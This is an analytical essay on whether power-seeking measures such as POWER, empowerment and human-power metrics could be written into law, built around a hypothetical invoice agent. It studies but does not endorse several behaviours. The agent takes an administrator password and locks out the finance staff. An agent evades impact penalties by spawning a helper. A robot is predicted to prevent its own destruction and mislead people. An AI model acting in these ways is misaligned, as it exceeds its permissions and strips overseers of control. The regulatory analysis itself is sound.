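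Two auditors with the same log and the same list would get the same answer, without having to imagine what might otherwise have happened. But people can disagree about the list. Three people independently judged 106 of the changes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, their majority judgment matched the program's 72 times. The program also ignores actions that only read information. If the invoice agent read the administrator password in a file, the program would report nothing until the agent used the password to change something.

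### What would have happened otherwise

The original measures require a model of what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the SafeLife experiments could run the same level without the agent. A regulator cannot rerun a month of a company's operations in this way. Courts do estimate counterfactuals, such as the profits a business would have made if a supplier had kept its promise. But relative reachability requires estimating everything the agent could have brought about in the counterfactual world, which is a much larger task than estimating one sum of money.

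Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent compared with this standard would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An invoice agent that did nothing for a month would leave every supplier unpaid. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different future, so ordinary work and serious damage can both get high scores.

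Recent methods still require someone to choose a point of comparison. Overman and Bayati assume a baseline action that causes no harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which the designer either fixes in advance or takes from an existing policy.

A statute could use the company's written authorisation as the baseline. The agent would then score 0 when the IT manager gives it the password for a legitimate job, because the administrator account would be the baseline. But a company could easily game the measure by authorising every agent to use every account on the first day. No agent would then ever score above 0 for taking a password, so the law would need separate limits on what a company may authorise.

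### Options held through another agent

Relative reachability and attainable utility both describe what one agent can do. Suppose the invoice agent doesn't take the password itself but starts a second agent that does. If the second agent obeys the first, the first agent can reach C and D, and its attainable utility rises by the same 0.5 as before. If the second agent doesn't take orders, and the auditor's model doesn't predict that it will bring about C or D by itself, the first agent's score stays at 0, even though an agent with all four options is now running on the company's systems.

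Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the seriousness of this gap depends on the baseline. Under stepwise inaction, an agent can defeat any impact measure by building a helper agent and then doing nothing, because doing nothing always incurs a penalty of 0. The penalty can still apply to the step that creates the helper, but only if the model predicts what the helper will do.

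According to Armstrong, comparing the world with one in which the first agent never acted closes the gap, as long as the measure isn't about one particular agent's abilities. But that comparison is the inaction baseline, under which the gridworld agent put the vase back on the belt. The law could instead add up the options of connected agents, though it would be hard to prove a connection to a helper that ignores its maker's orders.

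## Empowerment and goal attainment

*Empowerment*, a measure from research on adaptive systems, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry into future states. It requires neither the reward distribution used in POWER nor the set of auxiliary goals used in attainable utility preservation, so an auditor can calculate it without guessing what the agent wants.

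Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, argued that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more options. They treated actions as messages that an agent sends into the world, and asked how much of each message arrives. They didn't simply count the available actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

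### Actions as messages

Suppose the invoice agent is in the limited account and tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. Before the result comes in, an observer is uncertain by one bit about the agent's choice, and the outcome removes all of that uncertainty. *Mutual information* is the amount that observing one thing tells us, on average, about another. For an action a and a later state s, the formula is:

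I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)]

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability of state s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The sum runs over every action-state pair. For the coin-tossing agent, choosing A and getting A contributes ½ × 1 × log₂(1/½) = ½, and B contributes the same, so the total is 1 bit. If the agent always chose A, the total would be 0, because an observer would learn nothing new from the outcome.

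But an agent doesn't lose the ability to do B just because it always does A. Empowerment therefore uses whichever pattern of choices gives the highest mutual information:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all possible p(a)

Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a communication channel. If each action has only one possible result, the capacity is log₂ of the number of different results.

| Position of the agent | Outcomes still open to it | POWER | Empowerment |
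|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Limited account | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Administrator account | 4 | 4/5 | 2 bits |

This scale is better suited to a legal cap than POWER's. An agent that can do nothing scores 0, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, so going from 100 outcomes to 200 raises the score as much as going from two to four.

Unlike a simple count, empowerment depends on how reliable the actions are. If the accounting software did B instead of A, or A instead of B, 10% of the time, the limited account would score 0.53 bits. If it did so half the time, the score would be 0, although both outcomes would still be possible.

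*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the maximum matters, using an agent with 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picked its actions uniformly at random, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. The capacity, which is the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, is 1 bit, because the agent could choose the last action half the time. A regulator would probably want to use the capacity, since a dangerous action should count even if the agent rarely takes it.

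In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe the measure as local, universal and task-independent. They add that researchers applying it still have to make several choices that can change the result. An auditor would need an environment model, a list of actions, a number of steps to look ahead and a decision about which results count as different.

Klyubin and colleagues made that last decision by looking only at what the agent itself perceives. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice the neuron firing. In law, this definition would make cheating easy. If the accounting system replied "request received" after all four outcomes, and the agent could see nothing else, its empowerment would be 0 even if it had the administrator password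 and could lock out the finance staff. A legal version would have to measure effects on the company's systems, whether or not the agent could see them.

An agent's score can also change because of what other agents do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. If a company's agent shared a system with a supplier's agent, switching off the supplier's agent could remove noise and push the score of the company's agent over a legal cap. Shah and colleagues also note that the exact channel capacity generally cannot be calculated when a system's dynamics are nonlinear, so they use an approximation.

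### Seven useless switches

Empowerment does not account for whether the results matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) showed that this can go badly wrong when a robot tries to give a person power.

In their example, a person can go to any of four rooms or flip any of seven switches. The person wants to reach one particular room and has no use for the switches. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work, and the person then has three steps in which to act.

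If only the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. The person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or wait throughout, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore keep the doors shut, and the person could not reach any of the four goals. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

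These scores are based on whole histories, while Klyubin and colleagues' basic definition uses only the end of the sequence. Three steps can produce 64 different switch settings, which would give the switches 6 bits, and the person can finish in one of five places, which would give the doors about 2.32. The switches still score higher, but two auditors using different definitions could report "empowerment" figures that differ by 3 bits.

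A cap on an AI agent's own empowerment would have a similar fault. Suppose the invoice agent can also choose among 16 typefaces for its letters to suppliers. With the limited account, it would have 2 × 16 = 32 possible results, or 5 bits of empowerment. With the administrator account and only one typeface, it would have 2 bits. A cap of 3 bits would therefore ban the agent with the limited account and allow the one with the administrator account.

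Measuring the increase instead of the total helps in some cases. If all 16 typefaces are available in both accounts, taking the password raises the score from 5 bits to 6, the same one-bit increase as when typefaces are not counted. But if the administrator account has only one typeface, taking the password lowers the score from 5 bits to 2. An auditor could exclude typefaces, but that requires judging which results matter, and empowerment was attractive mainly because it avoided that judgment.

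### Revealing a goal and reaching it

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to goals through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. It reaches that maximum if the doors work, because the observer sees which room the person enters. If only the switches work and the person keeps trying the doors, nothing happens whatever the goal is, so goal revelation is 0.

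They proved that four quantities always come in the same order. From smallest to largest, they are the minimum goal revelation guaranteed by success, the actual goal revelation, the information in the person's actual actions, and empowerment. If people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually work out the goal from the result, so a high success rate guarantees that the result reveals at least a certain amount about the goal. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the result can't reveal more about the goal than the information those actions carried. Empowerment measures the information carried by the best possible pattern of actions, so the person's actual actions can't carry more than that.

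A person needs a certain amount of empowerment to succeed reliably, but can have a great deal of it and still not succeed at all, as the switches example shows.

A cap on empowerment would still restrict what an agent could achieve, but only loosely. For four mutually exclusive goals, the theorem implies that an agent with 1 bit of empowerment can succeed at most 81% of the time on average. Two agents can also have the same empowerment even though few companies would regard them as equally safe. The limited account has 1 bit because it can always achieve A or B and never C or D. A faulty administrator account would also have 1 bit if it produced the intended outcome 81% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random.

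Goal revelation can stay the same even when a person stops achieving their goals. Suppose a clerk has one button to approve a payment and another to reject it, each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, and somebody swaps the wires. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of this case, the clerk's success rate falls from 90% to zero and the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap, because an observer who knows about the wiring can still infer what the clerk wanted. Empowerment doesn't change either, since the buttons still have the same number of distinguishable results.

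The example assumes that the clerk keeps pressing the same buttons. A clerk who noticed the problem could press the other button and get the right result. Power in the ordinary sense depends partly on what people know about the system they are using, and a measure that leaves out their behaviour can't account for this.

### Power that people keep

Heitzig had already proposed an alternative with another co-author. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start with a list of goals that a person might have. For each one, they estimate the person's *capability*, which is the probability that the person would reach the goal by trying, with a discount for delay. They then combine the capabilities:

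Individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

C is the capability for one goal, the sum runs over the whole list, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If delay is ignored, a person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes this as counting the "effective number of goals" that a person can achieve.

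The formula for combining capabilities follows from a set of axioms, proposed as requirements for any such measure. The score must go up when any capability goes up, must not depend on how the goals are labelled, and must stay the same when an impossible goal is added. If a person faces two unrelated situations, the total score must be the sum of the scores for each. Discounting every goal equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher.

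Another axiom, a preference for reliability, requires the score to rise when a person becomes a little less likely to reach a difficult goal and more likely, by the same amount, to reach an easier one. This requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success score log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The formula also gives different scores to the two invoice agents that empowerment could not distinguish, with 1 bit for the limited account and about 1.39 bits for the faulty administrator account.

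Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for human mistakes. It eventually falls as a menu gets longer, because people choose the wrong item more often. A robot that maximised empowerment would instead offer people as many options as possible.

Heitzig and Potham's approach requires a model of how people would behave for each goal on a list. It doesn't require finding out what a particular person wants, which they consider impossible to do reliably because people's goals change. Since the measure ignores what each goal is about, keeping one's job counts the same as choosing the office wallpaper, so the result depends on who writes the list. They warn that "convenient" goal lists and world models could lead to wishful thinking.

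For a legislator, the main difference is that this measure describes the power of people, so a law could protect that power directly instead of capping the agent's. Heitzig and Potham briefly mention a constraint that would forbid an AI system from letting long-term human power fall, or at least from letting it fall below its starting level. They point out that the system may have no available action that satisfies this constraint, and they spend most of the paper on a robot that tries to increase human power instead.

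In the invoice example, the clerk might want a payment to go out as billed, or might want to postpone, reduce or cancel it. When every payment needs the clerk's approval, the clerk can be certain of achieving any of these four goals and has 2 bits of power. In outcome C, the agent has removed the approval step. If the clerk catches only half of the payments in time to change them, then with ζ at 2, and ignoring delay, the clerk's power is log₂(1 + 3 × ¼), or about 0.81 bits. In D, the clerk has no access and every payment goes out as billed, which leaves 0 bits.

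A legal minimum of 1 bit would rule out C and D without restricting A or B. This fits the purpose of the American bill better than a cap on the agent's own score would. But the clerk's score depends on what the agent will do next. If an auditor were sure that the agent would take the password and then go to A, taking it would not lower the clerk's score. The auditor would have to predict the agent's behaviour to report a loss before it happened.

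Guaranteeing people a minimum level of power would not stop an AI system from gaining power too. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. People gain some power from this, but the robot may gain more. They also expect that a robot maximising their measure would prevent its own destruction in most cases, though it would usually allow people to pause it. It might mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped those people reach more goals.

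Protecting one person can also harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite experiments by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the environments. A law would therefore need to specify whose power counts and how to combine it. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group, the parameter ξ (xi) controls how far gains to some people can make up for losses to others. If everyone starts with 1 bit of power and ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for taking somebody's last bit. Raising ξ to 2 means that even unlimited gains to three others can't. A legislature should choose ξ, because an auditor couldn't determine the right value from a company's records.

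### How often the measures agree

The switches and the swapped buttons are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five possible outcomes, and wanted one of those outcomes. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the minimum guaranteed by success was 0.274 bits. The three values followed the predicted order in all 50,000 states.

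The scores were correlated. Within an environment, empowerment and revelation ranked about 88% of pairs of states the same way. The same state scored highest on both measures only 57.8% of the time, and on both revelation and the guaranteed minimum only 41.8% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Most of the disagreements were small. On average, the state with the most revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

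These conditions favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal someone might have, so nothing resembled the useless switches, and nobody had swapped the buttons. Agreement also declined as the number of actions and outcomes increased, and office software has far more than eight actions. A law that required companies to choose the design that leaves users the most power, without saying how to measure it, would produce many disputes that neither side could settle by checking the arithmetic.

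Turner and colleagues found cases where empowerment also disagrees with POWER. In one of their environments, empowerment depends on whether the analyst looks an even or an odd number of steps ahead, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. Similarly, if an agent could open either of two files at every odd step and had to return to the menu at every even step, its empowerment would be 1 bit when looking one step ahead, 0 bits at two steps, and 1 bit again at three. POWER combines all future steps in a weighted sum and approaches a single value as γ approaches 1.

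In another pair of environments, empowerment is the same at every horizon although one environment gives the agent more control. Suppose an agent chooses one of two suppliers on Monday, and one of two delivery companies is used on Tuesday. In one environment the supplier determines the delivery company, and in the other the agent chooses it independently. Empowerment is 1 bit in both environments, whether it is calculated from Monday's result or Tuesday's, but POWER is higher when the agent makes both choices. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to count whole histories, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does so. It would give 1 bit when the supplier determines the delivery company and 2 bits when the agent chooses both.

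### Empowerment on a budget

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) proposes a version of empowerment that uses the agent's budget, an input found in ordinary business records. Every action has a cost, and the calculation includes only sequences of actions that the agent can afford with its starting budget. Tsiokos calls the result "easy to audit and compare under matched controls". For example, if a temporary administrator login cost £20 and everything else were free, an invoice agent with £10 would have 1 bit of empowerment and one with £30 would have 2.

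The claim about auditing is reasonable for the small simulated worlds in which Tsiokos tested the measure, where the analyst knows every state and every probability. Even there, using the starting budget can give the wrong answer if the agent gets more money along the way. The result also depends on how far ahead the analyst looks and which effects count.

Two of Tsiokos's tests show that an auditor would also have to know whether an agent's actions affect what happens and how reliably the agent carries them out. In one, a clock determined what happened next and the agent's actions had no effect. The correct model gave 0 bits, but a model that wrongly counted the clock as the agent's choice gave 1. An auditor could make the same mistake with an invoice agent that appears to decide when to pay suppliers but only follows a calendar. In the other test, all actions were free and Tsiokos changed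 only the agent's skill, making its moves fail less often. The median score rose from 0.73 bits to 1.34. Two agents with the same budget and permissions can therefore have quite different scores.

A budget also restricts only the actions an agent has to pay for. If the invoice agent with £10 found the administrator password in a shared file, it would not need the £20 login, and its empowerment would be 2 bits.

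## Goals, world models and time horizons as unobservable inputs

A budget appears in a company's accounts, but most of the other inputs to the formal measures appear in no record, so an auditor has to choose them. A different reward distribution, environment model or discount rate, for example, can change an agent's POWER while its permissions and skills stay the same. If a law capped POWER at 0.75, then under the assumptions so far, the invoice agent's limited account would be legal, with a score of 2/3, and its administrator account would be illegal, with a score of 4/5.

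### Choosing the goals

Those scores come from drawing every reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The company might object that nobody would want an invoice agent to remove the clerk's approval or lock out the finance staff, and ask the auditor to fix the rewards for C and D at 0. An optimal agent in the administrator account would then go to whichever of A and B has the higher reward, and its POWER would be 2/3. It would comply with the cap even though it still had the password and could still reach C and D.

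| Reward distribution | Switched off | Limited account | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards random between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| The same, but C and D always worth 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, but A and B always worth 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Being switched off worth 1, everything else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the extreme case from Turner and colleagues, in which being switched off scores highest. The arithmetic is equally valid in every row. An auditor might try to choose a row by finding out this particular agent's goals, and the obvious evidence for those is its behavior.

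### What behaviour reveals about goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) developed three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and noted that all three face the same problem, because many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward function that gives 0 to every state makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour.

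Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of the invoice agent, and every copy leaves the password alone and goes to A. If the copies are optimal, no other outcome can be worth more to them than A. But the records fit an agent that values A at 1 and everything else at 0 and equally fit one that values A at 1 and C at 0.99. The two would behave the same way until A became unavailable, when the second would take the password. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from the alternatives, which here would be the first agent's. This may be a sensible way to train a robot to imitate an expert, but a regulator who used it would be assuming that the agent is harmless, which is the question in dispute.

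Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. If the agent is optimal, an observer learns almost nothing about the rewards in states the agent never visits, except that they are too low to make a visit worthwhile. An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative, provided that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because the frequencies then indicate how strong its preferences are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) offers a way to resolve the ambiguity for agents whose objective includes a reward for randomness.

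Some ambiguity remains even for agents that err in this convenient way. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus of γ when the agent takes the password and subtracts 1 when it makes its next move. Discounting reduces the later penalty to γ, so the two cancel and the agent behaves as it would without them. But an agent already in the administrator account faces only the penalty, so the optimal value of that position is 1 lower. Two auditors with the same unlimited records could therefore disagree about how much the administrator account is worth to the agent.

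Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is often harmless, because someone who only wants to reproduce optimal behaviour in the same environment can use any reward function that fits. An auditor measuring power needs more than this, since the calculation requires values for positions the agent may never have occupied. They also proved, using rewards that depend on where an action leads, that if the effects of actions change in enough states, a reward function learned beforehand can be essentially unconstrained in the new environment. A regulator who studied an agent in a test environment and applied the results to a live system would face this problem.

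Watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity if the observer knows how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns goals into actions, and they proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose any planner. An invoice agent that always goes to A may want A and be good at getting it, may want to avoid A and consistently fail, or may want nothing and go to A out of something like habit.

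Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out the perverse explanations as too complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Describing an agent as wanting nothing takes little more than a copy of its behaviour, and reversing both the goals and the competence of a sensible agent adds only a couple of minus signs. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about an agent's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

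People seem to share many normative assumptions about each other, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Courts rely on such assumptions when they infer what a defendant intended. It is doubtful how far these assumptions apply to AI systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that observers are often unsure of a model's beliefs as well as its goals.

That 2025 paper concludes that attributions of intention are very underdetermined when an agent's goals and world model are both uncertain. An invoice agent that uses the administrator password might want more control, or it might believe that the IT manager had approved this use. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that behaviour is optimal or errs at random in a particular way. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, according to *A Behavioural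 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that goals can be inferred from behaviour. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), neural networks inferred the motivations of language-model agents from their actions with 98–100% accuracy, although they inferred belief systems with at most 34% accuracy. The study used more than 1.5 million action sequences covering 36 behavioural profiles. But recognising one of a known set of motivations is much easier than discovering a goal that nobody has listed.

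Averaging over hypothetical goals avoids the need to infer the agent's actual goals, as Heitzig and Potham's list of possible goals does for human power. But the average is then a stipulation, not an estimate. A pollster can estimate the views of all voters more accurately by interviewing more of them, but there is no population of invoice agents with random goals for an auditor to sample. A score of 4/5 follows from the chosen distribution of goals, and no observation of the agent could show that the right score was 2/3.

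### Describing the world

The list of outcomes matters as much as the goals. In outcome B, the agent pays invoices early for a discount. A careful auditor might notice that the agent can pay one to ten days early and record ten outcomes instead of one. The limited account then has 11 outcomes, and its POWER rises to 11/12, well above the cap.

| Description of the outcomes | Limited account | Administrator account | Gap in POWER |
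|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.667 (1 bit) | 0.800 (2 bits) | 0.133 |
| B recorded as ten outcomes | 0.917 (3.46 bits) | 0.929 (3.70 bits) | 0.012 |
| A merged with B, and C with D | 0.500 (0 bits) | 0.667 (1 bit) | 0.167 |

The figures in bits are empowerment values. Both measures now show little difference between the two accounts, although only one account lets the agent lock out the finance staff. The company would presumably prefer the last row, which records only whether the agent has paid the invoices or interfered with the controls. Under that description, the administrator account complies with the cap.

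An auditor could treat the ten versions of B as the same by giving them all the same random reward, which would return the limited account's POWER to 2/3. But the auditor would then be using the reward distribution to decide which differences count, which again means choosing goals. Empowerment can't be corrected this way because it has no reward distribution.

Even auditors who agree on the outcomes may disagree about what the agent's actions do. Suppose they don't know whether the accounting software still accepts the commands for C and D, and the agent will find out when it logs in. The administrator account scores 4/5 if the commands work and 2/3 if they don't. At even odds its score is 0.733, which is legal, but it becomes illegal if the probability that the commands work exceeds 62.5%. An auditor could settle this by trying the commands on a copy of the software, but couldn't test the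 agent's suppliers or its bank this way.

An agent's measured power also depends on what it knows. In Turner and colleagues' example, one position leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, and another leads to a third easy one and two hidden ones. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows everything scores 2/3 in the first position and 3/4 in the second. An agent that can't find the hidden outcomes scores 2/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, which reverses the positions' ranking.

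An observer might be able to recover the environment model from the agent itself. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy. The proof covered agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removed both restrictions, although the recoverable model is less accurate when the agent acts partly at random.

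A recovered model would show the auditor something about what the agent could plan to do, but it might not describe the company's systems well. The 2025 paper notes that open, complex and unpredictable systems limit how accurately anyone can learn to model the real world, and its theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses the model it contains. The auditor may also have only limited evidence of the agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies cases in which behaviour fits several world models, and derives the set of actions an agent might take in a new situation instead of a single prediction, so a legal measure built this way might have to be a range.

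### When other people respond

What an agent can achieve often depends on somebody else. Suppose the clerk must approve early payments, and the invoices go out on their due dates if the clerk refuses. The limited account's permissions stay the same, but its POWER depends on how the clerk responds. It is 2/3 if the clerk always approves, 1/2 if the clerk always refuses, because only A is then possible, and 7/12 if the clerk approves half of the requests at random. If the clerk does whatever the agent's emails suggest, including changing the controls, all four outcomes are available and the account scores 4/5 without a password.

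*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar dependence in gridworlds where a simulated assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The paper measured *effective empowerment*, the information that an agent's actual actions carry into future states. It compared the bystander's score alongside the trained assistant with its score alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

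The bystander lost effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, a wider range than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. An inspector with only the floor plan could not have predicted the result. Reachability measures would also miss some of the loss because, as Yang and colleagues note, a place can remain reachable when the bystander no longer has any influence over getting there, for instance because the assistant decides when to clear the path.

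Yang and colleagues kept the bystander's behaviour fixed, but acknowledge that real people may adapt. If all the agents adapt to one another, their scores can't be calculated separately. Shah and colleagues calculate them together at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own behaviour. If a company's agent shares a system with a supplier's agent, this would require a model of both, including the one the company doesn't control. Heitzig and Potham instead average over the goals that other people might have, so somebody must stipulate those goals too.

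### How far ahead to look

Suppose the company replaces the administrator password with an application form. An agent that applies must wait for ten days, unable to do anything else, before the administrator account opens. If each day is one step and rewards are uniform, the waiting days bring an average reward of 1/2, and the best of the four outcomes brings 4/5 from then on:

POWER while waiting = (1 − γ¹⁰) × 1/2 + γ¹⁰ × 4/5

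When γ is 0.9, the waiting agent has a POWER of 0.60, which is less than the 0.67 that an agent in the limited account has for any γ. When γ is 0.99, the waiting agent's POWER rises to 0.77, which reverses the ranking and puts it over the cap.

The length of a step has the same effect. An auditor who keeps γ at 0.99 but counts in hours would have the agent wait 240 steps and give it a score of 0.53. Empowerment has no discount rate, but the number of steps matters just as much. Over a horizon of up to ten days, the waiting agent has 0 bits of empowerment and the limited account has 1. Over a horizon of eleven days or more, the waiting agent has 2.

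An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its discount rate either. Turner and colleagues proved that any agent's discount rate can be changed to any other without changing its optimal behaviour, as long as its reward function is changed to match. For example, suppose an agent with a γ of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for each step in A and nothing elsewhere. It behaves exactly like an agent with a γ of 0.5 that gets 5 in A, 4 in either account, 3.6 at the start and nothing elsewhere. Every state also has the same optimal value for both agents.

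Both agents discount exponentially, so each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Research on human behaviour suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so a delay matters more when it is near than when it is far away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that behaviour also leaves the reward function ambiguous for such agents.

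### Comparisons that hold for every goal

One kind of comparison holds under all these changes of goal. An agent in the administrator account can do everything it could do from the limited account, just as soon and with no added penalty. The administrator account is therefore at least as good for every reward function, and no reward distribution or discount rate can give it a lower POWER than the limited account. A lemma by Turner and colleagues implies the same for any two positions where one offers all the other's options on these terms. This result is stronger than their permutation theorem, which only counts how many reassignments of rewards favour each position.

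This result fits the earlier table of reward distributions, where the administrator account ties with the limited account in two rows and scores higher in the others. Splitting or merging outcomes doesn't reverse this order, as long as the auditor treats both accounts alike. The order also holds for empowerment, because extra actions can't reduce the maximum information that an agent's actions could carry.

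A rule could use this ordering without calculating any score. For example, it could forbid an agent from switching, without authorisation, to an account that has all of its current permissions and at least one more. Two auditors could apply the rule by comparing lists of permissions, and a company could make the same comparison before deploying the agent. This would meet most of the five tests' requirements for agreement and predictability.

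But the ordering can't support a cap, because it ranks accounts by power without measuring how much more power one has than another. It places an account above the limited one whether the added power is to use one more typeface in letters to suppliers or to lock out the finance staff. A legislator would still have to decide which additions matter.

Small differences between the accounts can also upset the ordering. If the administrator account needed one extra step to log in, an agent about to use it would have a POWER of 0.65 when γ is 0.5, slightly less than in the limited account. A company that wanted to escape the rule could add such a step. It could also remove from every administrator account one trivial permission that limited accounts have, so that the administrator's list of permissions no longer included everything on the limited account's list. An auditor could ignore trivial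 differences, but someone would have to decide which differences count as trivial.

For many pairs of positions, neither offers everything the other does. An account that offers A and C is better than the limited account for an agent that values C and worse for one that values B. If coin tosses determined which of 20 permissions each of two accounts had, one list would contain the other only about 0.6% of the time. Real permissions are not random, and companies often create an administrator account by adding powers to an ordinary one, so the comparison may work well for the kind of access that worries regulators. It would be less useful for comparing an agent that has money with one that has a large audience.

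The result also assumes that extra options do not harm the agent. An agent that chooses badly among many options may do worse when it has more of them. Other people may also react to the extra options. If the clerk stops approving payments as soon as an administrator logs in, the agent loses the clerk's approvals by taking the password, so its options with the password no longer include all the options it had without it.

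### Writing the inputs into a statute

A legislature could prescribe the inputs, as rules in other fields already do. The statute would set out a list of goals, a standard environment model and a discount rate that every auditor must use. This is a good reply to much of the argument so far, because a number can be useful in law without describing an agent's true goals, just as a blood-alcohol limit is useful without describing how well a particular person drives.

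The legislature could easily prescribe the discount rate and the length of a step, because each is a single number. The environment model would be much harder to prescribe. One standard model for all office agents would omit many of the permissions that make a particular agent dangerous. If each agent had its own model, someone would have to write it and decide again whether B is one outcome or ten.

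If a statute prescribed the inputs, an auditor could get the score wrong only by misapplying the statute, for example by misreading a permission or making an arithmetic mistake. There would be no true POWER value to compare the score with, whereas a driver's blood contains a certain amount of alcohol whatever the laboratory reports. The legislature would therefore need to justify the cap with evidence that agents above it cause more harm than agents below it.

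A fixed list of goals can also be gamed. Suppose the list contains A, B, C and D, and the agent learns to redirect the finance staff's payment alerts to an address that nobody reads. The staff would lose control almost as completely as in D, but the agent's score would not change, because this outcome isn't on the list. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which would close gaps of this kind but would not stop a company from adding goals.

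Outcome D would put the clerk's power below the legal minimum of 1 bit, because the clerk is certain to achieve only one goal. If the company adds three goals that the clerk can always achieve, such as making the approval screen blue, green or grey, the clerk's score becomes log₂(1 + 3), or 2 bits. The company then complies with the law even though the clerk still can't stop a payment.

The company need not do this deliberately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system that maximises a score based on people's capabilities can game the choice of its own list of goals. They also say of a related measure that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. A regulator could bar the company from setting the list and leave part of it unpublished, as examiners do with exam questions. That would make the score harder to game, but a company could no longer work out in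 advance whether its agent was legal.

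## Estimating power from an agent's records

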